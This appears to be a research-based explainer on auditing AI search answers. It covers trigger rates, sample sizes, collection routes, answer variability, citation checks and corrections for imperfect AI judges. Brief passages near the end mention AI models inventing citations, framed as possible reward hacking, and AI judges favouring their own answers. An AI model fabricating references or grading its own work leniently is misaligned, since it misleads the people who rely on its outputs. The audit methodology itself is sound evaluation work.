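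Country matters as well. Aral and colleagues got overviews for 67% of their searches in the United States, 7.4% in Iceland and none in France. They excluded searches that weren't in English, so the Icelandic figure covers only English searches with the location set to Iceland. Most Icelanders presumably search in Icelandic at least some of the time, and the rate for those searches could be quite different.

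Pew's 18% and Similarweb's 43% are more than a year apart, and some of the difference is real growth. The best evidence comes from Aral and colleagues, who ran an identical set of searches in both 2024 and 2025 and found that the US rate rose from 42% to 67%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) also reports growth, with 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush, another seller of search data, up from estimates of 13% to 20% a year earlier, a range that includes Pew's. Some of the growth may come from users rather than Google, because Similarweb also reports that people are typing longer searches, which are more likely to get an overview.

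But growth can't explain why Similarweb's figure of 43% is three times the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found in the same year. The share of questions can't explain it either, because at the trigger rates Xu and colleagues found for questions and for other searches, 61% of all searches would have to be questions to reach 43%. Similarweb doesn't say on its page which searches it counted or how it weighted them. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are unusual, so Similarweb's figure may well be closer to what Americans see on an ordinary day, but outsiders can't check it.

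The share of people who see AI answers can also be much higher than the share of searches that trigger them. In the month when 18% of the panel's searches produced an overview, 58% of the panellists made at least one search that did.

### How many answers does it take to rule out a rare harm?

If an auditor grades *n* randomly chosen answers and the true harmful share is *p*, the chance of finding nothing harmful is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who finds nothing harmful can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The upper limit on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

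To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is harmful, an auditor would need 30,000 answers with no harmful ones. If 13.7% of searches trigger an AI answer, that would take about 219,000 searches, four times as many as Xu and colleagues ran. Using only searches phrased as questions would cut the number to about 46,000, but the result would apply only to answers to questions.

The limits are much looser for individual topics. Xu and colleagues collected 74 overviews about health. If an auditor graded all 74 and found none harmful, the share of health overviews that are harmful could still be as high as 4%.

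The rule also assumes that the answers are independent. If an auditor runs 3,000 searches ten times each, and a search that gets a bad answer once gets one every time, the 30,000 answers count as only 3,000, and the limit is one in 1,000. If repeated answers were independent, the limit would be one in 10,000. The actual limit is somewhere in between, because the text changes from run to run but often draws on some of the same pages. Running many different searches once each is therefore a better use of the budget than repeating fewer searches.

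### Oversampling risky topics

An auditor with a limited budget can run more searches on subjects where a bad answer would do the most damage, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of real searches are about the safety of medicines (this figure and the results below are invented), and 26.6% of those produce an overview, the rate Xu and colleagues found for health. If an audit of 100,000 searches kept that 1% share, 1,000 searches would be about medicines, and they would produce 266 overviews. If half of the audit's searches were about medicines instead, they would produce 13,300.

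If an audit of 100,000 searches, half of them about medicines, finds 27 harmful answers, all in the medicine half, the raw rate is 270 per million. That is far too high, because medicines make up only 1% of real searches. To correct for this, the auditor weights each group's results by its share of real searches divided by its share of the audit. For medicines the weight is 1% ÷ 50%, or 0.02, so the 27 cases count as 0.54 and the estimate falls to 5.4 harmful answers per million searches. If medicines were really 2% of searches, the estimate would be 10.8, so an error in the assumed share causes a proportional error in the result.

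The audit found no harmful answers in the 50,000 searches that weren't about medicines, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 60 per million. Such searches make up 99% of what people really search for, so the audit could have missed up to about eleven times as much harm there as it found among medicines. Its estimate for search as a whole is therefore poor, even though oversampling produced a good one for medicines.

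The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out a standard compromise in 1934. To estimate an overall total as precisely as possible, an auditor should sample each group in proportion to its real share multiplied by how much its results vary. For rare harms, that variation grows with the square root of the harm rate. If searches about medicines produce harmful answers 100 times as often as other searches, they should get about ten times their natural weight, or roughly 9% of the audit. An auditor who cares mainly about medicines might still prefer the even split.

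Weighting the results works only if the auditor draws the searches within each group at random. Repeatedly rewording a search until the answer goes wrong may find more failures than a random sample would. But the auditor can't weight those failures to estimate how often people see them, because nobody knows what share of real searches they represent.

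## How do researchers collect the answers?

Auditors have five main ways to run their chosen searches and save the results, and each reveals a different part of the system.

| Route | What the auditor gets | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Automated browser | The whole page, with ads and ordinary results | What people with accounts and histories see |
| Commercial scraping service | Answers and links as tidy data, from many countries | How the service obtained them |
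| Developer interface | A named model and, for some systems, the pages it retrieved | The settings and layout of the consumer product |
| Sock puppets | The effect of one chosen trait | How real people with that trait behave |
| Browser extension or data donation | What real users received | What people who decline to take part receive |

An automated browser types in a search and saves the page, much as a signed-out visitor would see it. The auditor's software then has to find the answer on the page, which is hard because Google often changes the underlying code. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) recovered an overview from 134 of 351 searches in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. If the software misses an overview, the search looks like one that produced none, which lowers the measured trigger rate.

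Scraping services such as SerpApi collect the answers for a fee. Grossman and colleagues compared SerpApi's results for 100 searches with those from a signed-in browser on an author's laptop. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, giving more weight to sources near the top. The overview sources from two SerpApi runs scored 0.67 against each other, and those from SerpApi and the laptop also scored 0.67. SerpApi therefore added no visible distortion, although one laptop can't represent everyone's account.

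A developer interface can show researchers more than the product does. In the shopping audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's web search returned an average of 37 pages per question through this interface, but the answer cited only about three.

Auditors of AI assistants can give a sock puppet its traits through conversation or browsing. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers reveal an interest in horse riding to a browser assistant, then ask it for three holiday activities. If one involves horses, they count the answer as personalised. Scripted puppets behave predictably, so *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents run the accounts. That should make the behaviour more varied, but not necessarily more realistic.

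Real users can copy the answers they receive and send them to researchers, or install an extension that records them, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment on clicks. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), 800 people pasted questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and copied back the replies. The researchers limited the survey to 13 questions because people dropped out of longer ones.

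### Two large collections

Xu and colleagues built their own automated browser to crawl trending searches from 13 March to 21 April 2026. It ran each search from Amazon's servers in northern Virginia, in a new copy of Chrome with no cookies or history, so that one search could not affect the next. When it found an overview, it expanded the full text and saved it with the links and the rest of the first page of results. If Google asked for proof that the visitor was human, the browser did not try to provide it.

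The researchers then fetched the cited pages and stripped out menus and other clutter. They skipped social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the links, and kept only the visible part of 262 paywalled pages. The resulting dataset is unusually complete because it includes the answer, most of its evidence and the competing ordinary results. But every search came from one US network and a visitor with no history.

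Aral and colleagues covered many more places in less depth. They used SerpApi and changed its location setting for each country. Their first wave, in October and November 2024, covered the seven countries where Google publicly offered overviews. They returned to those seven between 28 August and 5 September 2025, then covered 236 more countries and territories from 14 October to 13 November. The "24,000 queries" in the paper are their 11,372 searches, rounded up to 12,000 and counted once for each year. One run per search, country and year produces the paper's 2.8 million results:

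11,372 × (7 + 243) = 2,843,000

The 2024 wave did not test the other 236 countries, so the reported growth from 7 countries to 229 compares Google's official availability with a measurement. Google also announced an extension to more than 100 countries on 28 October 2024, before the first wave had ended. The growth within the original seven countries is much better supported. With over 11,000 searches per country, the margin of error from sampling searches is under one percentage point for the US trigger rate, even with one run per search.

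Comparisons between countries in 2025 are weaker because the wave that included the United States ended more than five weeks before the wave for the other 236 began. They also depend on SerpApi's location setting, which evidently had some effect, since searches set to France returned no overviews. But the setting may not reproduce everything a person searching from Paris would see.

### How far is the developer interface from the product?

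Developer interfaces are convenient, and many audits use them instead of the consumer product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested this shortcut in September 2026 with 117 real shopping questions, each asked three times. As soon as the ChatGPT or Gemini website answered, their program sent the same question to the matching developer interface. Of all the sites cited in at least one of the two answers, only 12.0% appeared in both for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

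Some of this difference would appear between any two runs. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, compare chatbots with a subtraction that also works here:

gap = average overlap between repeats on the same channel − overlap between channels

For ChatGPT, repeats overlapped by 26.0% on the website and 37.9% through the developer interface, an average of 32%. The gap is therefore about 20 points, and the same calculation gives 22 for Gemini. Gemini's developer interface was also 44 points more likely than its website to cite YouTube and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit, so an auditor who used it to study source bias would badly overstate the website's reliance on both. Part of the gap may come from the channels using different models, since ChatGPT's website does not show signed-out users which model it uses.

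The gap in accuracy seems smaller. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on the same benchmark questions through both channels. The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interfaces. Neither adding the products' suspected hidden instructions nor changing the available settings closed the gap. But the researchers turned web search off where they could, so the figure may not apply to search answers.

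The difference can also change direction between model versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found nearly twice as much negative behaviour through ChatGPT-4o's developer interface as in the chat product. With ChatGPT-5, the chat product showed slightly more. Auditors therefore can't apply a standard correction. Google also had a point when it objected that AlgorithmWatch had tested Gemini through the wrong channel.

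### Asking the same question twice

Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 searches twice at the same moment. The two sets of ordinary results overlapped by 78%, the pages cited in overviews by 66%, and those cited by Gemini by 46%. Overlap was lower in studies with more time between runs. It was 41% for overviews in the shopping audit, which repeated searches after about two and a half hours, and 16% for searches that Xu and colleagues happened to run on different days. The longer gaps may explain much of this difference, but so may the choice of searches, since sources for trending news probably change faster than sources for settled facts.

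*Don't Measure Once* (2026) separates the two explanations by asking the same questions repeatedly within a day and on different days. Differences within a day are mostly due to randomness in the system, while any extra difference between days suggests real change.

Answers with different sources can still give the same advice, so Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared the answers themselves, using 200 questions that call for a list. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity each question 50 times each for Germany and the United States, collecting 60,000 answers in four days in July 2026. Two answers to the same question named different items first 32% of the time. In about four in ten of those cases, both lists contained both items, but in a different order.

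Both answers can be right, since several board games can deserve a recommendation. But an auditor who asks once and reports that ChatGPT favours a particular game may be reporting a chance result. Questions written by the researchers also produced more consistent answers than questions from existing collections, so auditors who write their own questions may underestimate how much answers vary.

### More repeats or more searches?

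Suppose an audit finds that 10% of answers are wrong. Every search might have a 10% chance of a wrong answer, or one search in ten might always get a wrong answer. A single run of each search can't distinguish these cases, but two runs can. If an auditor runs 1,000 searches twice, both answers should be wrong for about 10 searches in the first case and 100 in the second.

Say the auditor finds 40 such searches, or 4% (all the figures in this example are invented). Statisticians measure variation as variance, which the auditor can split into two parts:

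total variance = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

variance between searches = 0.04 − 0.10² = 0.03

variance within searches = 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06

A third of the variation comes from some searches being more error-prone than others, and the rest comes from chance differences between runs. If the auditor runs *n* searches *r* times each, the standard error of the overall error rate, meaning its typical sampling error, is √((0.03 + 0.06/*r*)/*n*). A budget of 1,000 answers then gives:

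| Searches | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.10 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.90 points |

If a new search costs no more than repeating an old one, new searches give a more precise estimate for the same money. But an expert may need an hour to establish the right answer to a medical question and only a few minutes to grade each reply. Suppose preparing a search costs eight times as much as collecting and grading one answer, and the variance is 0.06 between runs of the same search and 0.03 between searches. The best number of runs per search is then √(8 × 0.06/0.03), or 4. The money for 1,000 searches run once would pay for 750 run four times, which cuts the standard error from 0.95 percentage points to 0.77.

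An auditor studying a single search, such as which broadband company ChatGPT usually names first, also needs to run it repeatedly. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified the most common first item if it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. If the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. Comparing how often websites are cited requires repeats too. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sampled answers daily and every ten minutes, and found that many apparent differences in how often sites were cited were within the range of random variation.

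### Location, device and history

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini 300 questions through their developer interfaces. They varied the location declared in each ChatGPT request and the network they used to query both systems. ChatGPT's answers depended on the declared location, down to the city, but not on the network. When asked for "credit unions in my area", it named different local institutions for Boise and New York. Gemini ignored declared locations in a pilot test, and its answers depended on the network's country, even for some questions unrelated to place. An auditor in Toronto who set the location to Boise would therefore get ChatGPT's answers for Boise but Gemini's answers for Canada.

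For overviews, Grossman and colleagues found that the device mattered more than the city. The overlap between cited pages fell from 66% to 64% when they compared Austin with Newark, and to 55% when they compared a phone with a desktop computer. Trivial changes in wording, such as "what's" for "what is", lowered the similarity of the sources from 0.69 to 0.49 on the scale that gives more weight to top-ranked sources. The effect of language is harder to isolate, because translating a search also rewords it, and most of these audits used mainly English.

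Hannák and colleagues found no measurable effect of search history on Google's ranked results, but chatbots can also store facts about their users. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from developer interfaces and 35% of answers from people's own accounts. Some of this difference may have nothing to do with personalisation, because developer interfaces and user accounts can give different answers even when the user has no history.

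Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, isolated the effect of memory by building an open test system that kept the search results fixed. Across 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. A stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points.

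These effects are large for a memory of one or two sentences. They show how the models use such memories, but not how often ChatGPT or Gemini stores them. An audit that uses fresh browsers would miss these effects.

### When pages and models change

Xu and colleagues sometimes saved cited pages hours or days after the overview appeared. By then weather forecasts had changed, so a correct temperature could look like an unsupported claim. In their climate category, which was mostly weather searches, 48% of claims matched the cited pages, compared with 89% overall. Saving the pages immediately would help, but an overview may also get temperatures from Google's own weather feed, which might not match the linked page.

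A company can also replace the model partway through an audit. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared two successive versions of GPT through the developer interface and found that the versions' benchmark scores differed by an average of 4.5 percentage points. A change of that size during the 40-day crawl of trending searches would have been hard to spot, because the searches also changed every day.

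An auditor can watch for this by regularly running a small, fixed set of searches alongside the main sample. Chen and Koudas did a brief check of this kind, repeating their questions from the same connection three days later. Source overlap fell by at most 0.05 beyond the usual noise, while changing the country lowered Gemini's overlap by as much as 0.43.

### Tighter limits on automated access

In January 2025 Google began requiring browsers to run JavaScript, code that builds the page on the user's device, to show search results. Simple programs that only download pages stopped working, so auditors had to run full browsers, which are slower and cost more to run. In August Microsoft closed the developer service that supplied Bing's ordinary results. In September Google dropped a setting that put 100 results on one page, so collecting that many now takes about ten requests. Auditors need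 these longer lists to check whether a page cited in an overview also ranks somewhere below the first page.

Buying the data has also become less dependable. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi over its scraping. SerpApi supplied the data for the studies by Aral and colleagues and by Grossman and colleagues.

Limits on access also affect the size of audits. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues gathered 2,528 real requests for commercial advice but tested only a small subset because of constraints on scraping the consumer websites. Wang, Baumann and colleagues asked no more than 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At that pace, collecting the 30,000 answers needed to rule out a harm that affects one answer in 10,000 would take 25 days.

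## How can thousands of answers be graded reliably?

Grading answers can take far longer than collecting them. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), people paid to check AI search answers against the pages they cited took about four minutes per answer. At that pace, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to grade 30,000 answers. Many large audits therefore use an AI judge, a language model that replaces the human grader, but its mistakes carry over into the audit's results.

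### What to compare an answer with

One method is to ask questions that already have agreed answers. For *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions built by OpenAI. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* gives the example of when Bob Marley's home became a museum, for which the overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. An AI judge can grade such answers quickly because it only has to compare two short pieces of text, though it can still make mistakes. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second objection is harder to address because many real searches ask for advice or an explanation and have no single right answer.

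People can grade answers against a codebook, a written set of rules for assigning labels. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for answers about pregnancy and baby care. They avoided AI judges for almost all of the grading, partly because an earlier study of similar searches had found a correlation of only 0.62 between an AI judge's scores and people's. A codebook can cover faults that an answer key would miss, such as a missing medical warning. But grading by hand is slow, and some subjects, such as the election questions in the audit of Bing Chat, need expert graders.

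The third method is to check an answer against the pages it cites. Because the evidence comes with the answer, the auditor needs less expertise and no answer key. This makes it the easiest method to use on a very large sample, but it measures whether the cited pages support the answer, not whether the answer is accurate.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues turned this third method into two measures that later audits still use:

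citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that make a claim about the world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites two pages that both support it, the second cites one irrelevant page, and the third cites nothing. Citations support one of the three sentences, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations support their sentences, so precision is 67%. An answer that cited every page on the web would have high recall and very low precision. Pages also get credit for jointly supporting a sentence, as when one page says that cycling is good for the heart and another says that it lowers cholesterol.

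In early 2023, 34 trained annotators applied these measures to four services, using 1,450 searches for each. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, though these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Recall varied widely between services. It was 68.7% for Perplexity and 11.1% for YouChat, and the average without YouChat would have been 65%.

An answer can have high precision without being useful. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, and the lowest ratings for usefulness, apparently because it copied so closely from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution.

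Grading whole sentences also hides detail. "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims, and if the sentence fails, the grade doesn't show which claim was at fault. Splitting answers into atomic claims and grading each one separately avoids this problem.

### From an overview to a verdict

Xu and colleagues checked the atomic claims in Google's overviews in two steps, using an AI model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, as the judge.

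First, Grok extracted the claims. It split sentences into single facts, removed duplicates and replaced words like "it" with names, so that each claim made sense alone. One overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, the event at which American football teams pick new players, became 13 claims. The overview said that ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes would broadcast the draft, but the published list of claims leaves out only ESPN.

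The instructions also had Grok leave out advice. It would keep "glyphosate kills grass" for the next step but drop "spray glyphosate over the whole lawn." This limits what the results can show about harm, since advice may be the most dangerous part of an answer on subjects like health or money.

In the second step, Grok received the claims and the text of the cited pages. It gave each claim one of five labels and quoted the evidence for its choice. Grok was instructed to check that numbers belonged to the right people or things, because a page can contain all the figures in a claim but use them to describe different people or things.

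| Label | Example claim | What the cited pages said | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for writing *Sinners* | The same | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m. | That time was for 2025; ceremonies usually last about three and a half hours | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 | One page gave 2023, another 2024 | 1.4% |
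| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | It loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | AXS sells Coachella tickets | Nothing about AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted clear and vague claims as supported and the rest as unsupported, which gives the 11% failure rate. Their test was more lenient than Liu and colleagues' in two ways. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. The "vague" label also covered claims with weak evidence. In an example from the instructions, a page that mentions "several hardware upgrades" is enough to support the claim that a phone has a better camera. If vague claims counted as unsupported, the failure rate would be 15.4%.

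The test was also too strict because the researchers had skipped social media and video pages. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the skipped pages supported all of those claims, the failure rate would fall to roughly 5.3%.

### What 100 checked verdicts can prove

To validate the first step, two people reviewed 1,379 claims that Grok had extracted from 100 random overviews. They found 24 faulty claims, so precision was 98%. None of the 24 misrepresented the overview, and half were faulty because they didn't make sense on their own. The reviewers also found 273 facts that Grok had missed, which put recall at 83%. The missed facts could be better or worse supported than the rest. If they failed twice as often, the overall failure rate would rise from 11% to about 13%.

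For the second step, two people relabelled 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label. They agreed with 98 and disagreed with one clear verdict and one vague verdict. This agreement rate may not hold across all claims, because the sample contained as many ambiguous verdicts, which cover 1.4% of all claims, as clear verdicts, which cover 84.6%. With one error in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among clear verdicts runs from 0.1% to 25%, so anywhere from about 100 to more than 20,000 of Grok's 82,933 clear verdicts could be wrong.

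A wrong verdict affects the failure rate only if it changes whether a claim counts as supported. Xu and colleagues report that both wrong verdicts were too generous, but they don't give the labels that the people chose instead. Vague is the least generous of the supported labels, so the claim that Grok wrongly called vague must have been unsupported. The claim it wrongly called clear could have been either vague or unsupported. If it was vague, correcting for the errors raises the failure rate only from 11.0% to about 11.3%. If it was unsupported, the rate rises to about 15.5%, because that one claim represents 5% of all the clear verdicts.

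Even if none of the 20 clear verdicts missed an unsupported claim, up to 14% of all clear verdicts could still be wrong in this way, which would be enough to double the failure rate.

The perfect agreement on omitted claims may also be weaker evidence than it looks. The human checkers compared each verdict with the pages that Grok had matched to the claim, but Grok was instructed to match no pages to omitted claims. If the checkers saw no other pages, they could not have found a supporting passage that Grok had overlooked.

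Larger checks are feasible. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, had three people label 200 examples for each of five kinds of judgement. Its AI judge's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If Xu and colleagues had checked 200 clear verdicts and found the same 5% error rate, the interval would have run from about 2% to 9%.

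### When people and AI judges disagree

All these checks treat people's labels as correct, but the labels are sometimes wrong. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with human assessors from the US standards agency NIST. Both rated whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence, and they agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentences. Judged against the assessors' labels, GPT-4o was far too lenient, choosing "no support" only 1,211 times compared with their 2,338. But another person, who regraded 537 of the sentence-passage pairs to study the disagreements, agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). Both kappas are low, which suggests that the task is hard for people as well as for GPT-4o.

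On other sentences, the assessors saw GPT-4o's rating before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may have come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o. People who validate an AI judge should therefore label the claims without seeing its verdicts.

A newer model, GPT-5 Mini, did better on a similar task, agreeing with assessors on about 81% of a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). The track's organisers agreed with the assessors about as often when they checked a small sample of the assessors' work.

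An AI judge can also become less accurate when the material it grades changes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used automated checks to find invented references. One step, which accepted references as real without further review, had passed validation on earlier data but failed on the new collection. The whole first automated stage agreed with people on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent references from ones missing from its databases.

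AI judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. The effect extended to answers from models in the same family. It was much clearer on code than on simple instructions, where it was statistically significant for only two judges. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

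However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families and found no significant favouritism in any of them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told whose work they were grading. Telling a judge that a piece of work was its own raised the score even when that was untrue. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that a judge may score its own family's answers higher because they really are better.

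Grok and Google's Gemini come from different companies, so this bias is probably a small problem for Xu and colleagues. It would matter more in an audit that used Gemini to decide whether Google or ChatGPT gave better-supported answers. Auditors can reduce the risk by hiding product names and using a judge from a company that isn't in the comparison.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An auditor who knows how often a judge errs can correct the total without finding the individual mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The judge's flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

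observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, a judge flags 9% of claims as unsupported. It catches 90% of unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of supported ones (its specificity). The true rate of unsupported claims is then (0.09 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 6.9%. Out of 1,000 claims, 69 are unsupported, and the judge flags 62 of them. It also wrongly flags 28 of the 931 supported claims, so nearly a third of its 90 flags are false alarms.

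The result depends heavily on specificity. The true rate would be 4.7% if specificity were 95%, and 9.0% if it were 99%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes uncertainty about the judge in the margin of error. If people labelled 200 supported and 200 unsupported claims to measure this judge, the 6.9% would have a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way, however many claims the judge graded. Almost all of that margin comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labelling 300 supported and 100 unsupported claims instead would cut it to about 2.1 points.

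Xu and colleagues used Grok's labels to choose which 100 verdicts to check, so their results show how often each label is right. The formula uses sensitivity, the share of truly unsupported claims that Grok catches, which can't be read directly from those results. Weighting the labels by their share of claims gives a rough estimate. Grok caught about 98% of unsupported claims if people judged the one claim that it wrongly labeled "clear" to be vague, but only about 71% if they judged that claim to be unsupported.

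Borrowing error rates from another study can give absurd results. GPT-5 Mini's results in the test by Lawrie and colleagues imply a sensitivity and specificity of about 81% each. Correcting an observed rate of 11% with those values would give a true rate of about −12%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that one judge's error rates can vary even between two models answering the same questions. Fiedler measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 as a judge of answers from Google's Gemma and 0.38 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen. Using one set of error rates for two models can even make the worse one look better, so an audit that compares Google with Perplexity should measure the judge separately on each.

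### Combining a few human grades with many AI grades

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct way to correct the total. The AI judge grades every claim, and people grade a small random sample of them. The auditor subtracts the people's rate from the judge's rate on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's overall rate.

Suppose the judge flags 9% of all claims, and people then grade a random 500 (again, the figures are invented). In that sample, the judge flagged 46 claims, or 9.2%. People found 36 unsupported, or 7.2%, and the judge had flagged 33 of those. The judge's rate in the sample was 2 points too high, so subtracting 2 points from 9% gives an estimate of 7% for all claims. The margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, compared with 2.3 points if the auditor used only the 500 human grades. People would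 have to grade about 1,060 claims to get the same precision without the judge.

A biased judge doesn't bias this estimate, because the sample measures the judge's bias. But if the judge is very inaccurate, its noise can make the margin of error wider than it would be with the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's grades less weight when they are poor.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference can be more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula. According to Lee and colleagues, however, it can give wrong results when the human sample differs from the full set, for instance if people grade only sports claims and the audit covers every topic. The formula still works in that case if the judge is equally reliable on every topic. An auditor who can draw a random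 sample of claims for people to grade should usually prefer prediction-powered inference, because it doesn't require that assumption.

### Why 98,020 claims count as fewer

Claims from the same overview tend to succeed or fail together. If Google's model misreads a page, several claims may be wrong, and if the auditor fails to save a page, all the claims that depend on it may look unsupported. In the data from Xu and colleagues, 42% of overviews had no unsupported claims, compared with about 22% if every overview had 13 claims and each claim failed independently 11% of the time. Another 64 overviews had no supported claims, which would almost never happen by chance to an overview with 13 claims. Overviews vary in length, which explains some of this pattern but probably not most of it.

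Survey statisticians adjust for clustering with the design effect, the number by which it multiplies the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation between claims in the same answer

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews, or about 13.1 per overview. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same overview, the design effect is 1 + 12.1 × 0.2, or 3.42, so the 98,020 claims carry as much information as about 28,700 independent ones. The effective number may be even lower because many searches were repeated on different days.

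Clustering makes little difference to the overall failure rate, since it only increases the margin of error from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The uncertainty about Grok's clear verdicts is many times larger, and collecting more overviews would not reduce it. Clustering matters more for small topics. The 74 health overviews would contain about 970 claims at the average rate, but these would provide only as much information as about 280 independent claims.

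The correlation between claims in the same overview also affects how auditors should choose claims for people to check. Grading every claim in 38 overviews would produce about 500 human labels, but this correlation means they would provide only as much information as about 145 independent ones. Taking one claim from each of 500 overviews avoids this problem, but people then have to read many more pages.

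## How often are the answers wrong or unsupported by their sources?

Newspapers most often quote figures from the tests that Oumi ran for *The New York Times*. The Star, which carried the Times article, reports that AI Overviews answered 85% of the 4,326 SimpleQA searches correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two tests. With this many questions, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the overviews almost certainly improved.

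The share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. In Oumi's own account, the February figure is 39%.

### What Oumi counted

OpenAI's GPT-5 judged only whether each overview answered the question correctly. If the question asked when a museum opened, an overview with the right year but the wrong street address would count as correct. Oumi used its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the sources supported each claim.

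To test whether a source supported a claim, HallOumi++ used only the source's title, its web address and the passage that Google's link pointed to. A claim supported only elsewhere on the page would therefore fail. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have drawn on text outside those passages.

An overview also failed if even one of its claims did, so a judge that rarely errs on single claims can still fail many overviews wrongly. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims. Overviews in Xu and colleagues' data averaged 13 claims, and the chance that the judge accepts all 13 in a fully supported overview is 0.97¹³, or 67%. It would wrongly fail about a third of such overviews. Oumi adjusted its results for such errors, but the hand check it describes covered only 25 accurate overviews.

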